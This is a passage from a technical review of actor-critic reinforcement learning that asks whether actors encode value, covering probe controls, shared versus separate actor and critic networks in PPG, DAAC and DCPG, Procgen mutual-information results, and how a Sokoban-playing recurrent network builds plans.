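| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, less credit for earlier actions | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

Directly supervised networks reached gains of about 0.46 on parity and 0.60 on divisibility by 3. Given five times as much training, A2C with full credit learned the divisibility task, and its reward and the probe's gain rose together, to 0.95 and 0.34, but on parity it stayed at the level of random play.

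Parity is a permutation automaton, which means no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. A 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves them unchanged, so the agent has to keep track of the whole sequence. In a task that depends only on the last digit, each new symbol makes the earlier ones irrelevant. Allchin suggests that permutation automata are hard to learn because later random symbols obscure the connection between an early action and the final reward.

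He then trained PPO agents on 153 new automata and counted a failure if the probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over guessing. This happened on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others. A more flexible, nonlinear probe confirmed 103 of the 106 failures.

Agents rarely did well when the probe could not decode the hidden state. They earned at least 85% of the best achievable reward on only 2 of those 106 automata, and their median was 48%. Across all the automata, agents reached 85% on 28, and the state was decodable on 26 of those. On another 21 automata, the state was decodable but agents earned less than 85%. The tasks are small and synthetic, but the results support the view that an agent usually has to learn the hidden state when good play depends on it.

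Parity shows that the same reasoning doesn't apply to value. A perfect player wins for certain if it controls the last symbol and half the time if it doesn't, so at every point before the last symbol its chance of success is 0.75, whether the state is even or odd. The agent must know the state to choose the last symbol correctly, but the state doesn't help it predict its return until that symbol has appeared.

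In the divisibility task, value depends on the state, but knowing the value isn't enough to choose the right digit. With one digit to go, remainders of 0 and 1 both have a value of 0.75, yet the agent needs to append a 0 in the first case and a 1 in the second. A remainder of 2 has a value of zero, because neither digit makes the number divisible.

An agent that knows the state and the time remaining has all the information it needs to calculate the optimal value. But Allchin probed for the state, not for an estimate of return. He also edited activations along the direction the probe associated with the state. In seven networks he had trained to predict the state as an extra task, these edits produced the action the automaton's rules called for in 32–68% of cases, compared with 0–21% for random edits of the same size. Those actors used the state to choose actions, which they could do without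 estimating their chance of winning.

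## What changes when the actor and critic share a network?

When an actor and a critic share a network, the critic's loss trains the features the actor uses to choose actions. A probe may then find a representation of value in those features even if the actor's own training would never have produced one. Sharing is common in agents that learn from images and also occurs in language models, so it affects how to interpret much of the evidence on what actors represent.

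### One set of features, two outputs

In the shared design, a common stack of layers turns the observation into a list of features. Two small output layers, called heads, read the same features. One computes action probabilities and the other computes V. Training minimizes a single weighted loss:

L = L_actor + β · ½(V − R)²

Here L_actor is the negative of PPO's objective, R is the return the critic is trained to predict, and β is a fixed weight, such as 0.5. Training updates the shared layers using the sum of the two gradients.

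On average, the actor's loss doesn't train the features to distinguish the rich state from the poor one. The critic's loss does, because it can't become small unless V differs between the two states.

The actor and value heads can use different features from the shared network. One feature could hold the state's value and feed only the value head, while another feeds only the actor head. Value would then be perfectly decodable from the shared features without affecting any action.

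The actor's and critic's losses interfere when they depend on the same weights. Suppose the actor's gradient would raise a shared weight by 0.1 and the critic's would lower it by 0.4. If the critic's loss is weighted by β = 0.5, the weight falls by 0.1, which makes the actor worse. The balance also depends on the scale of the rewards. The critic's gradient with respect to the features is (V − R) times the value head's weights. If every reward is ten times larger and those weights grow to match, both factors grow tenfold and the gradient grows a hundredfold, while advantage normalization keeps the actor's gradient the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both features that predict value well but don't help the policy improve and inaccurate critics that destabilize training.

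### Phasic Policy Gradient

Separate networks avoid this interference, but the actor then loses a useful training signal. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton et al., 2020) compared the two designs on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and found that PPO did much worse with separate networks. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) attributes this to the actor's gradients, which are sparse and noisy, whereas the critic's loss gives the image-processing layers a denser signal.

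Cobbe and colleagues' algorithm, PPG, alternates between a policy phase and an auxiliary phase. In the policy phase, PPO trains an actor and a critic with separate networks. After 32 rounds of this, the auxiliary phase makes six passes over the states from all those rounds. In a process called value distillation, an extra value head on the actor's network learns to predict return, and its gradient trains the actor's features. A penalty for changing the action probabilities keeps the actor's behaviour nearly constant during this phase. The extra head has no other function, since the separate critic supplies the advantages.

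PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every game. More passes in the auxiliary phase generally helped, with little further gain after about six. The extra passes could have helped by improving the actor's features or by making the critic more accurate, and Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the features mattered more in these games. Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance, and they suspect this is because each auxiliary phase disturbs the policy.

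A single-network version of PPG did almost as well as the two-network version. It blocked the value gradient from the shared layers during the policy phase and let it through during the auxiliary phase. In both versions, the value gradient reaches the actor's features only in the auxiliary phase, so much of PPG's advantage seems to come from this timing.

### Does predicting value make the actor overfit?

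Raileanu and Fergus argue that features learned for estimating value can harm an actor on levels it hasn't trained on. They give the example of two levels of the Procgen game Ninja, in which the agent earns 10 for reaching a goal that is always to its right. The opening scenes differ only in appearance, and the best action in both is to move right. But a PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.999, the opening states are worth about 9.76 and 9.51.

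The opening image doesn't show how long the level is, so the critic can only predict the values of both levels correctly by recognizing each one. One level has a black background and the other a blue one, so the critic can learn that black means a higher return. In a shared network, the actor's features then contain information about colour that is useless on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this memorization in an agent trained on 200 levels. Its value estimates rose almost linearly through an episode, as they would if the network could predict how many steps remained. An agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't show this pattern.

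DAAC uses separate networks and trains the actor's features to predict the advantage instead of the value. The advantage of moving right should depend much less on the length of the level than the value does. An extended version, IDAAC, adds a network trained to predict which of two observations from an episode came first, and trains the actor's features so that this network does no better than chance. This discourages the features from encoding how much of the level remains.

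After training on 200 levels per game, DAAC scored 162.3 on new levels, IDAAC 163.7 and PPG 152.2, on a scale where PPO scores 100. PPG did better than DAAC on the training levels, scoring 144.5 against 131.0. When Raileanu and Fergus made DAAC predict value instead of advantage, its test performance fell in a comparison on four games.

They also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents with larger value errors did better on new levels. This is weaker evidence because the number of levels could explain both the larger errors and the better performance. A larger set of levels is harder to memorize and also teaches a more general policy.

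### A shared network with a delayed critic

*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022) returns to a single shared network. In its algorithm, DCPG, most updates train only the actor, while a penalty discourages changes to the value head's outputs. Less often, the critic trains on a much larger store of data, while another penalty discourages changes to the policy. Learning to predict value still shapes the actor's features, but only through these delayed updates.

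The delay addresses memorization by the critic. Moon and colleagues compared the directions of the critic's gradients in different states to measure whether correcting its estimate in one state also tends to correct it in others. In PPG, the gradients agreed less as the number of training levels increased, which suggests that the critic was learning levels one by one. The gradients agreed more in DCPG than in PPG.

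The two groups' test scores, again relative to PPO, rank the methods differently:

| Algorithm | Networks | What trains the actor's features besides the policy loss | Raileanu and Fergus | Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Shared | Value, at every update | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | Separate | Value, periodically | 152.2 | 160.3 |
| DAAC | Separate | Advantage | 162.3 | 136.7 |
| DCPG | Shared | Value, periodically | | 184.5 |

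Tuning probably explains much of the reversal between PPG and DAAC. Moon and colleagues used the same settings in every game, and they note that the original DAAC results used different settings for each game.

Another experiment tested whether DCPG's benefit comes from the features or from better advantages. In one variant, a separate critic, trained as in PPG, supplied the advantages, and the delayed value head only trained the actor's features. In a comparison on four games, this variant still did better than PPG on new levels. Value prediction can therefore give an actor features that generalize, which is evidence against the view that it always encourages overfitting.

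### Large, varied batches

Garcin and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. Some of the information about value in an actor's features holds across levels, such as how close the agent is to a visible goal. The rest is specific to particular levels, like the black background. They express this using mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With Z for the features, V for value and L for the identity of the level:

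I(Z;V) = I(Z;V|L) + [I(Z;L) − I(Z;L|V)]

The first term is the value information common to all levels, and the bracketed term is the part specific to each level. If the level-specific part grows while everything else stays the same, the features contain more information about which level the agent is in.

Distillation from a small batch can succeed by learning facts about a few levels. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, a PPO batch contained 16,384 steps, from 64 games run in parallel for 256 steps each. A PPG auxiliary phase used 32 such batches, or 524,288 steps. This larger dataset favors features that predict value in many levels over shortcuts that work in only a few.

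To test this, they varied the amount of data used for distillation while keeping the number of gradient updates equal. Information about the level increased mainly because of the extra updates. The agent's performance and the value information in its features improved only when distillation used large, varied batches. They were reproducing an experiment from *PPG Reloaded* (2023), which had also found that varied data mattered, along with limiting how much the policy changes. It found that PPG's success was not due to infrequent distillation or heavy reuse of data for the critic, as researchers had thought.

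The explanation leaves some questions open. The features of PPG's actor carried about 76% of the available information about the level, compared with 52% for a PPO actor with a separate critic, yet PPG performed better. More level information raises only an upper bound on the generalization gap, so it doesn't necessarily make the agent worse. *DNA* (2022) distils value in a separate phase, as PPG does, but uses only the current batch, so its designers evidently didn't consider a large store of data essential.

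Value may not be the only useful thing for the actor to learn to predict. Garcin and colleagues found that training the actor to predict how the environment changes helped in PPG and DCPG, which use large batches for this training, but not in PPO. Training it to predict the advantage made no noticeable difference, which casts some doubt on Raileanu and Fergus's explanation for DAAC's success. Garcin and colleagues suggest that the actor benefits from information that holds across levels, and that whether this information concerns value matters less.

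### Is the problem a lack of capacity?

Separate networks have about twice as many parameters as a shared one, which could explain why they sometimes do better. Garcin and colleagues tested this by training PPO agents with 0.6 to 4.8 million parameters. A separate actor and critic still outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters as the two combined.

The comparison also changes how much the actor and critic are trained. The shared network was trained on both losses for three passes over each batch, while the separate actor was trained for one pass and the separate critic for nine. Cobbe and colleagues had found that one pass was nearly always enough for PPG's actor, and that PPO needed more only because its critic was undertrained. Being able to train the two at different rates is an advantage of separate networks, but it is distinct from avoiding a conflict over features.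 The extra critic training may also be why Garcin and colleagues saw PPO improve with separate networks when Cobbe and colleagues saw it get much worse.

### Image encoders trained only by the critic

DDPG and soft actor-critic usually have separate actor and critic networks, but in versions that learn from images, the two often share an encoder, the layers that turn an image into a short list of numbers. Learning an encoder from reward alone is difficult. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that soft actor-critic scored 836 on a simulated running task when given the body's position and velocity, but only 366 when given images.

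Yarats and colleagues added a second task, reconstructing the image from the encoder's output. Learning became unstable when the actor's and critic's gradients both trained the encoder as well. They attributed the instability to the actor's constantly shifting gradient and to randomness in the type of encoder they had used. In their final algorithm, SAC-AE, the critic's loss and the reconstruction task train the encoder, and the actor's gradient stops before reaching it.

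*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) introduced DrQ, which drops the reconstruction task and trains on randomly shifted copies of each image. The actor and critic share four convolutional layers, followed by separate layers for each. Only the critic's training updates the shared layers. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) uses the same arrangement with DDPG, and *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) calls it standard practice.

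In a DrQ agent, the actor receives image information only through an encoder trained to predict Q. The level of Q affects the encoder's update but not the actor's. So if a red background signals a bonus that the agent receives whatever it does, the encoder has to preserve the colour, although the actor's later layers may discard it.

Blocking the critic's gradient instead can also work. In *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025) trained TD3 agents that processed observations with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. When both losses trained a shared transformer, the gradients grew to extreme values and performance collapsed. When only the actor's loss trained it, the agent did about as well as with separate transformers. Stability came from stopping one of the two gradients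 in both this study and the image experiments, but the results don't show which gradient is better to block in general, because this study used only three runs per agent and simulated tasks very different from those in the image experiments.

### Value heads on language models

A language model normally converts its final features into a score for every possible next token. A value head converts them into a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual form as V = w·h + b, where h is the list of features and w and b are learned. A linear probe has the same form. If the value gradient also trains the layers below the head, it therefore adjusts the language model to make a linear probe for value succeed.

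Some systems share a network between the actor and critic, while others keep them separate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that a separate critic led to higher reward than a shared network. The separate critic could also start as a copy of the reward model, the network that scored the summaries. *T1* (2026), which trains a language model to work in a computer terminal, uses a separate critic as large as its actor, so two networks of 122 billion parameters alternate on the same hardware.

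Sharing a network can save memory and training time. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, used PPO to train a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions and has a language component of 7 billion parameters. A small value head on the shared network led to about as much reward as a separate critic, which trained 35% slower and needed 81.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 44.4. They ran each design only twice, so they could have missed a small difference, but sharing clearly didn't ruin training. The model had already learned from a large set of robot demonstrations, so it may have depended less on the actor's or critic's loss to build its features.

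### What a probe finds in a shared network

When the actor and critic share a network, the critic's loss is enough to explain why a probe can decode value from the shared features. The actor's training might have produced the same information, but the probe can't distinguish between the two sources. Often the actor has no hidden layers of its own to probe instead, because a common design has a single linear layer between the shared features and the action scores.

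In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021), McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues trained a simulated robot gripper to pick up objects and plotted the activations of what they call policy networks. In trained networks, states with similar rewards lay close together. But each network had both an actor head and a critic head, trained with one combined loss. The plots also show the reward at each step rather than the return, and that reward depended mostly on how close the gripper was to the object. A network with random weights showed similar organization when its input was a compressed code of the image, so some of the structure came from the input.

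Some recent agents share features without creating this problem. *ADAPT* (2026) trains a robot to navigate using sound and depth images, with a value head that reads the actor's features but can't change them. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) applies the same restriction to a critic that reads the actor's memory. Both papers use the restriction to keep training stable, but it also makes the critic much like a probe. The pursuit critic also receives the true state of the environment, so it could predict value well even if the actor's memory contained nothing useful. The *ADAPT* critic receives only the actor's features, so its accuracy depends on what those features encode after supervised training and the actor's own training.

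## Can value be read from an actor trained separately from its critic?

Value can be read from at least some separately trained actors. Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on the Procgen games and found that the actor's features kept about 90% of the value information in the screen image, although those features were never trained with a value loss. Much of this information may simply pass through from the image. Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for DDPG or soft actor-critic.

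### Probes and mutual information

A value probe can learn to predict either the return the agent later collected, which is noisy, or the critic's estimate, which is smoother but includes the critic's errors.

The usual score for a linear probe, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. The test data should come from episodes that the probe didn't train on, because neighbouring steps look so alike that a probe could succeed by recognizing the episode. Allchin, for example, put each episode entirely in either the training set or the test set. A nonlinear probe, which is a small neural network, can find value in more complicated formats, but it can also do more of the calculation itself.

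Mutual information doesn't depend on how the information is encoded. The network computes the features from the observation, so they can't contain more information about value than the observation does.

A linear probe's score has no such limit. In the earlier example of an agent on a line, position x has a value of −x². If the agent's positions are evenly spread between −1 and 1, a linear probe on x has an R² of 0, because value falls equally in both directions from the center. If x first passes through two untrained units, one that outputs x when x is positive and one that outputs −x when x is negative, a linear probe on their outputs has an R² of 0.94. The network has learned nothing about value and has only put the position into a format that suits a linear probe better.

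### What a probe has to beat

An untrained network of the same design is therefore an essential comparison, along with the raw observation. Neither shows whether the probe has succeeded by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this, using probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, so a probe can do well only by memorizing which word has which label. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity:

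| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it was much better at memorizing. Selectivity can change which layer seems to hold more information. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the model's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Comparing probe accuracy on an actor's features and a critic's could mislead in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe.

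In a video game, levels can be used in place of words. The researcher assigns each training level a random number and trains a probe to predict it. If the probe predicts these numbers about as well as it predicts value, it may be identifying the level in both cases.

Time needs a similar control, because value often rises or falls steadily through an episode. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's chain of thought into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for states early in the chain, so to check that the probes detect more than position, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position and trains new probes on them. The original probes outperformed the shuffled-label probes in all 50 cases at the main layers. For an actor, the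 researcher would shuffle values among states with the same number of steps remaining.

In some tasks, no control of this kind can separate value from a simpler quantity. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) trained probes to predict the output of a network's critic head. It concluded that the more successful probes were probably counting the squares the agent would step on, a number that almost completely determines value in Sokoban.

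### Value in policies that never had a critic

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, applied many of these controls to robot policies. The policies learned to copy demonstrations from camera images and written instructions, without a reward or a critic. Their target for the probe was 0 at every step of a failed attempt. In a successful attempt it was 0.99 raised to the number of steps left, so it approached 1 near the end. Linear probes had these R² scores on held-out attempts:

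| Source of features | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (robot policy) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5 (robot policy) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (image model) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (image model) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Pi0 (robot policy) | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Robot's own position sensors | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Share of time remaining | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The two image models had never controlled a robot, yet they scored almost as well as the best policies. Most of the score therefore seems to come from what is visible in the scene. Pi0 did worse than a random projection, so a policy doesn't necessarily hold this information in a form that a linear probe can read.

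Time remaining scored poorly partly because the value target is 0 throughout a failed attempt, however much time is left. As a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of states from the same task and timestep. The Pi0.5 probe gave the higher score to the state with the higher value about 92% of the time, versus 50% with shuffled labels. So the probe wasn't just detecting the task or the time, although it could have been detecting something visible, such as a dropped object.

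Learning to act may also make value easier to decode. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the share of time remaining in successful attempts. The R² was 0.83 for Pi0.5 and 0.69 for the vision-language model it was built from. In a successful attempt, time remaining is closely related to value, though not identical to it. So if a separately trained actor carries more value information after training, that information need not come from the critic.

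### What Garcin and colleagues measured

Garcin and colleagues trained PPO, PPG and DCPG agents on all 16 Procgen games, both with shared and with separate actor and critic networks. Each agent trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps. They then ran the trained agents on the same levels and drew 4,096 timesteps at random from completed episodes. They defined value as the discounted return the agent actually collected from each timestep to the end of the episode, so their figures don't measure agreement with the critic.

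They estimated mutual information from each timestep's three nearest neighbours. Roughly speaking, the estimate is high if timesteps with similar features also have similar returns. For PPO, separating the networks changed the information in the features as follows, relative to a shared network:

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
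| Value | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| The features at the next step | −96% | +324% |

The rise of 37% is surprising, because separating the networks removes the only loss that trains the actor's features to predict value. To find out where the extra information came from, Garcin and colleagues calculated the share of the observations' information that the features retained (with standard errors):

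| Features | Value information retained | Level information retained |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network | 89.3 ± 2% | 65.2 ± 3% |
| Separate actor | 90.1 ± 4% | 52.3 ± 3% |
| Separate critic | 93.7 ± 3% | 88.4 ± 2% |

The change in level information comes entirely from a change in the share that each network retained. That share fell from 65.2% to 52.3% in the actor, a relative drop of 20%, and rose to 88.4% in the critic, a relative increase of about 35%. The observations therefore contained about as much level information as before.

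For value, the share of information retained barely changed, so the observations themselves must have become more informative. The arithmetic supports this fairly decisively if the averages across games can stand in for a single game. A shared network that already retains 89.3% of the value information in its observations could gain at most 12% by retaining all of it. To hold 37% more from the same observations, the actor would have to retain 122% of what they contain.

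These figures only partly match the view that an ideal actor ignores everything that doesn't affect its choice. The PPO actor discarded nearly half the information about the level but little of the information about value. In PPG, where the actor also learns from value distillation, the separate actor retained 94.1 ± 2% of the value information, only about four points more than in PPO.

### How a separate critic could affect the actor

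The actor and critic had separate networks and optimizers, so the PPO critic could affect the actor only through the advantages. Garcin and colleagues consider two ways this influence could increase the information about value in the actor's features.

A separately trained critic can still affect how much value information the actor's features contain, because it influences which data the agent collects. Suppose two routes to a goal are equally good, but a counter showing the remaining reward is visible along one of them. If errors in the critic's estimates make that route look slightly better, the agent will take it more often and see the counter more often. The actor's observations will then contain more value information, and so will its features, even if the actor hasn't become any better at extracting it.

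The other explanation is that knowledge passes from the critic to the actor through the advantages, so the actor learns to extract value information it would otherwise have discarded. If so, the share of value information the actor retains should rise. Since that share didn't change noticeably, Garcin and colleagues favour the data-collection explanation for PPO. They don't draw a conclusion about PPG and DCPG, where distillation explicitly transfers knowledge about value to the actor.

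They also tested changes to the critic's training alone. In most cases, the observations contained more value information when the critic was trained with MICo, an extra loss that arranges a network's features according to differences in value. Training the critic to predict the environment's dynamics instead made the observations more informative about the agent's actions. Information about the level stayed roughly constant, which is consistent with the agent's behaviour causing these changes, because the agent can't choose its level. With MICo on the PPO critic, the actor retained 93.9 ± 2% of the value information, which is not clearly different from 90.1 ± 4%.

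As in the three-action problem, a baseline can influence behaviour even though it cancels out of the expected gradient. These agents also used a λ of 0.95, so their advantages included some of the critic's forecasts.

The critic's influence can harm performance. Adding the MICo loss to the critic generally lowered PPO's scores in Procgen, and Garcin and colleagues warn that some losses that improve the critic's predictions may keep the agent from reaching the best policy. When they also trained the actor to predict advantages, scores rose sharply and the observations contained less information about value. They suggest that the actor's extra loss cancelled the critic's bias.

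### How far the conclusion holds

The evidence that the observations changed is stronger than the evidence that no knowledge passed through the advantages. The shares for the shared network and the separate actor differ by 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.5, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 10. Since the shared network had less than 11 points left to gain, the test can't rule out a transfer that filled most of that gap.

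The shared network is also an awkward baseline because the critic's loss trained its features. We might expect an actor trained without that loss to retain less value information. It could have retained the same share because it learned about value through the advantages instead, or because any reasonably large network would preserve most of the information in its input. Testing an untrained network would help distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

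One result suggests that the critic can change what the actor extracts. When MICo was applied only to the critic, the share of level information in the PPO actor's features rose from 52.3 ± 3% to 60.4 ± 3%, a difference of about two standard errors. The information available about the level hardly changed. However, the actor also trained on different data, so this doesn't prove that knowledge passed through the advantages.

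Better play could also make observations more informative about value. If an agent never scores, its return is always zero, so observations carry no information about it. Once the agent succeeds in some situations and fails in others, what is on the screen can help predict its return. PPO scored higher with separate networks, so part of the 37% may come from better play and not from the critic's effect on which data is collected. But better play can't explain the MICo result, where value information in the observations generally rose while scores fell.

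The estimator adds another uncertainty because it judges similarity by the distance between images. A Procgen image consists of 12,288 numbers. A change of background can alter thousands of them, while a nearby enemy that is about to end the episode may alter only a few. Garcin and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator sometimes underestimates the information in the observations, which can put the share retained above 100%. They cap such results at 100%.

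The cap can hide differences between agents. If one agent's shares in four games are 80%, 90%, 110% and 120%, and another's are 80%, 90%, 150% and 160%, both average 92.5% after capping. The estimate of value information in the observations could also rise merely because states with different values became easier to tell apart by distance. Garcin and colleagues got broadly similar results with other numbers of neighbours and other distance measures, but all these versions could share a bias.

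The 96% fall in information about the next step's features is hard to reconcile with the high value retention. Returns at consecutive steps are usually almost equal, so features that carry a lot of value information should also carry information about the features one step later. The two results are compatible if the absolute amount of value information is small, or if the estimator misses much of the information that two high-dimensional feature vectors share. A linear probe for value on the same activations would be a useful check.

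Garcin and colleagues also didn't test whether the actor uses the information it retains. When they trained the actor to predict the environment's dynamics, the actor's share of value information fell to 62.6 ± 12% in PPO and from 92.3 ± 7% to 80.9 ± 4% in DCPG. DCPG's scores tended to improve. This hints that an actor can do without some of the value information it normally retains, but the DCPG estimates are imprecise and the extra training changed many other things.

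### The gap for DDPG and soft actor-critic

Garcin and colleagues ran a smaller set of experiments on four simulated control tasks with distracting videos in the background. They report that separate actors and critics specialized there too. All their algorithms were on-policy, meaning they learn from data the current policy has just collected. They suggest future work on off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic, which reuse older data.

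Other researchers have examined the features of trained actors, but for different properties:

- Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SleepWalking*, probed a PPO actor for a walking robot that can't see the ground. In the last layer before the output, linear probes predicted the robot's velocity with an R² of 0.76 and the slope of the ground ahead with an R² of 0.66. An extra loss had trained earlier layers to reconstruct these quantities.
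- *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) compared shared and separate PPO networks on Atari games. It measured feature rank, roughly the number of independent directions that the features use, and found that the value loss lowers it in a shared network.
- *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026), which takes TD3 as its representative algorithm, found that a policy for the simulated runner HalfCheetah moves through a repeating sequence of phases.
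- Mastikhina and colleagues measured feature rank in soft actor-critic's actors. Changing how training combined the two critics' estimates affected the critics' features but had no notable effect on the actors'.

None of these studies tested for value. No published study appears to have probed for value in a DDPG, TD3 or soft actor-critic actor, or in a separately trained PPO actor on Atari.

The Procgen results don't show whether a probe could read value from an actor trained with DDPG or soft actor-critic. Both algorithms train the actor on the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action, which doesn't indicate how high the estimate is, and they use stored data from many earlier policies. Their inputs are also often short lists of joint positions and velocities instead of images. A hidden layer of 256 units can preserve nearly all the information in such a list, even with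 random weights. A successful probe would therefore be weak evidence that the actor had learned to represent value, unless the same probe did worse on an untrained actor.

### An experiment that could fill it

The most informative task would include something that affects value but not the best action. For example, half of a simulated walker's episodes could have a red background that signals a bonus. The critic would have to track the colour, which the actor could ignore. The rest of the value would depend on the walker's posture and speed, which also determine the best action.

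The researcher would train DDPG and soft actor-critic agents whose actors share no layers with their critics. Mastikhina and colleagues have already separated the image encoders in DrQ, so a suitable design exists. Every network would process the same fixed set of states, taken from several agents' episodes, so that differences in data collection couldn't affect the comparison. The researcher would obtain the values by resetting the simulator to each state and running the agent's policy from there several times.

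Besides an untrained actor, the comparison needs a copy of the trained actor that has never had a critic. A new network with the same design would learn by supervised training to output the trained actor's action in each state. It would behave almost identically, but it would have received no slopes from the critic. Probes for value and for colour could then give results like these:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
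|---|---|
| The untrained actor, the copy and the trained actor all score equally well | The networks pass along information from the observation |
| The copy and the trained actor score equally well on value and better than the untrained actor, but not on colour | Learning which actions to take made value easier to decode |
| The trained actor scores better than the copy on both value and colour | The critic's slopes left extra information about return in the actor |

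The probes should also have to predict which of two states has the higher value when both have the same time remaining and nearly the same best action. Otherwise a probe could predict value from the action alone, as it could for the agent on a line.

A variation could separate the two explanations for the PPO results. Two actors would train on the same recorded data, one using advantages from an ordinary critic and the other using advantages from a critic trained with MICo. If the second actor retained more value information when both processed the same images, the extra information would have come through the advantages. PPO can learn from another agent's data only while the two policies remain similar, so the recordings would have to be short. The test is easier with soft actor-critic, and Mastikhina and colleagues have already trained its actors on other actors' data.

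## Do actors use the value information they contain?

Researchers have found internal plans and goal locations that trained agents use to choose their actions, but no internal estimate of return that agents clearly use in this way. The best candidate is in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The network develops competing plans, weakens those that run into obstacles and follows the strongest. This evaluation seems to measure whether a plan can work more than how much reward it will earn.

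### What an edit has to show

A probe can find value information that the actor never uses, so testing whether the actor uses it requires editing the activations. Suppose a probe with weights w predicts the return of going left from the activations h. Adding w to h raises the supposed estimate, so an actor that uses it should go left more often. Subtracting w should make it go left less often. A large edit can also change the actor's actions by disrupting the network so badly that it acts almost at random, so the usual control is to add a random vector of the same length as w.

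Changing an actor's behavior more than a random edit does is fairly weak evidence that the actor uses value information. In a layer with thousands of activations, a random direction is almost at right angles to everything the network uses, so editing along it may do little. Editing the actor's representation of where the exit is would also have a larger effect than a random edit, so a test for value needs more specific predictions. For example, raising the represented value of one route should make the actor more likely to take it without changing where the actor represents the walls or the goal. The experimenter should also edit well before the output, because changing activations that already encode the next action will change the action no matter how the network chose it.

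### Sokoban without a built-in planner

In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one move can make the level unsolvable. Programs for puzzles like this usually use a model of the rules to search, trying out sequences of moves and comparing the results. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network could learn to play well without a model or a search procedure.

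Guez and colleagues' network, called a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), keeps a memory laid out like the board. The version that later researchers studied has three layers of 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number per square. The network updates all three layers three times before every move, mostly by combining information from neighbouring squares, and carries the result over to the next move. Guez and colleagues trained it with an actor-critic algorithm in which, as in PPO, the critic provides a baseline. After a billion steps, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set, compared with 96% for a large image network without a memory. It also solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

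One would expect a planner to benefit from extra time, but Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour alone. Later researchers looked inside the network.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels of a trained DRC and classified 59 as path channels, which store planned moves. A "box right" channel, for example, is highly active on squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others moves up to 50 steps ahead, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square and, later, another box down from the same square.

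A plan starts as short path fragments next to the boxes and targets. Small grids of weights, called kernels, then extend the fragments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels that continue a path straight have larger weights than those that turn it. Walls and targets add negative activation, which stops a path from growing through them. When a fragment from a box meets one from a target, they form a complete route.

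If a path reaches a dead end, the same kernels carry the negative activation back along it. In one level, the path growing back from the target went straight at a junction, turned at a wall and then hit a second wall. Negative activation spread back and weakened the path at the junction, which allowed the other branch to grow and reach the box.

The directions at each square also inhibit one another, so a small lead for one direction grows until the others switch off. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. When they deleted the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. They found similar channels and kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

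### Editing the plan

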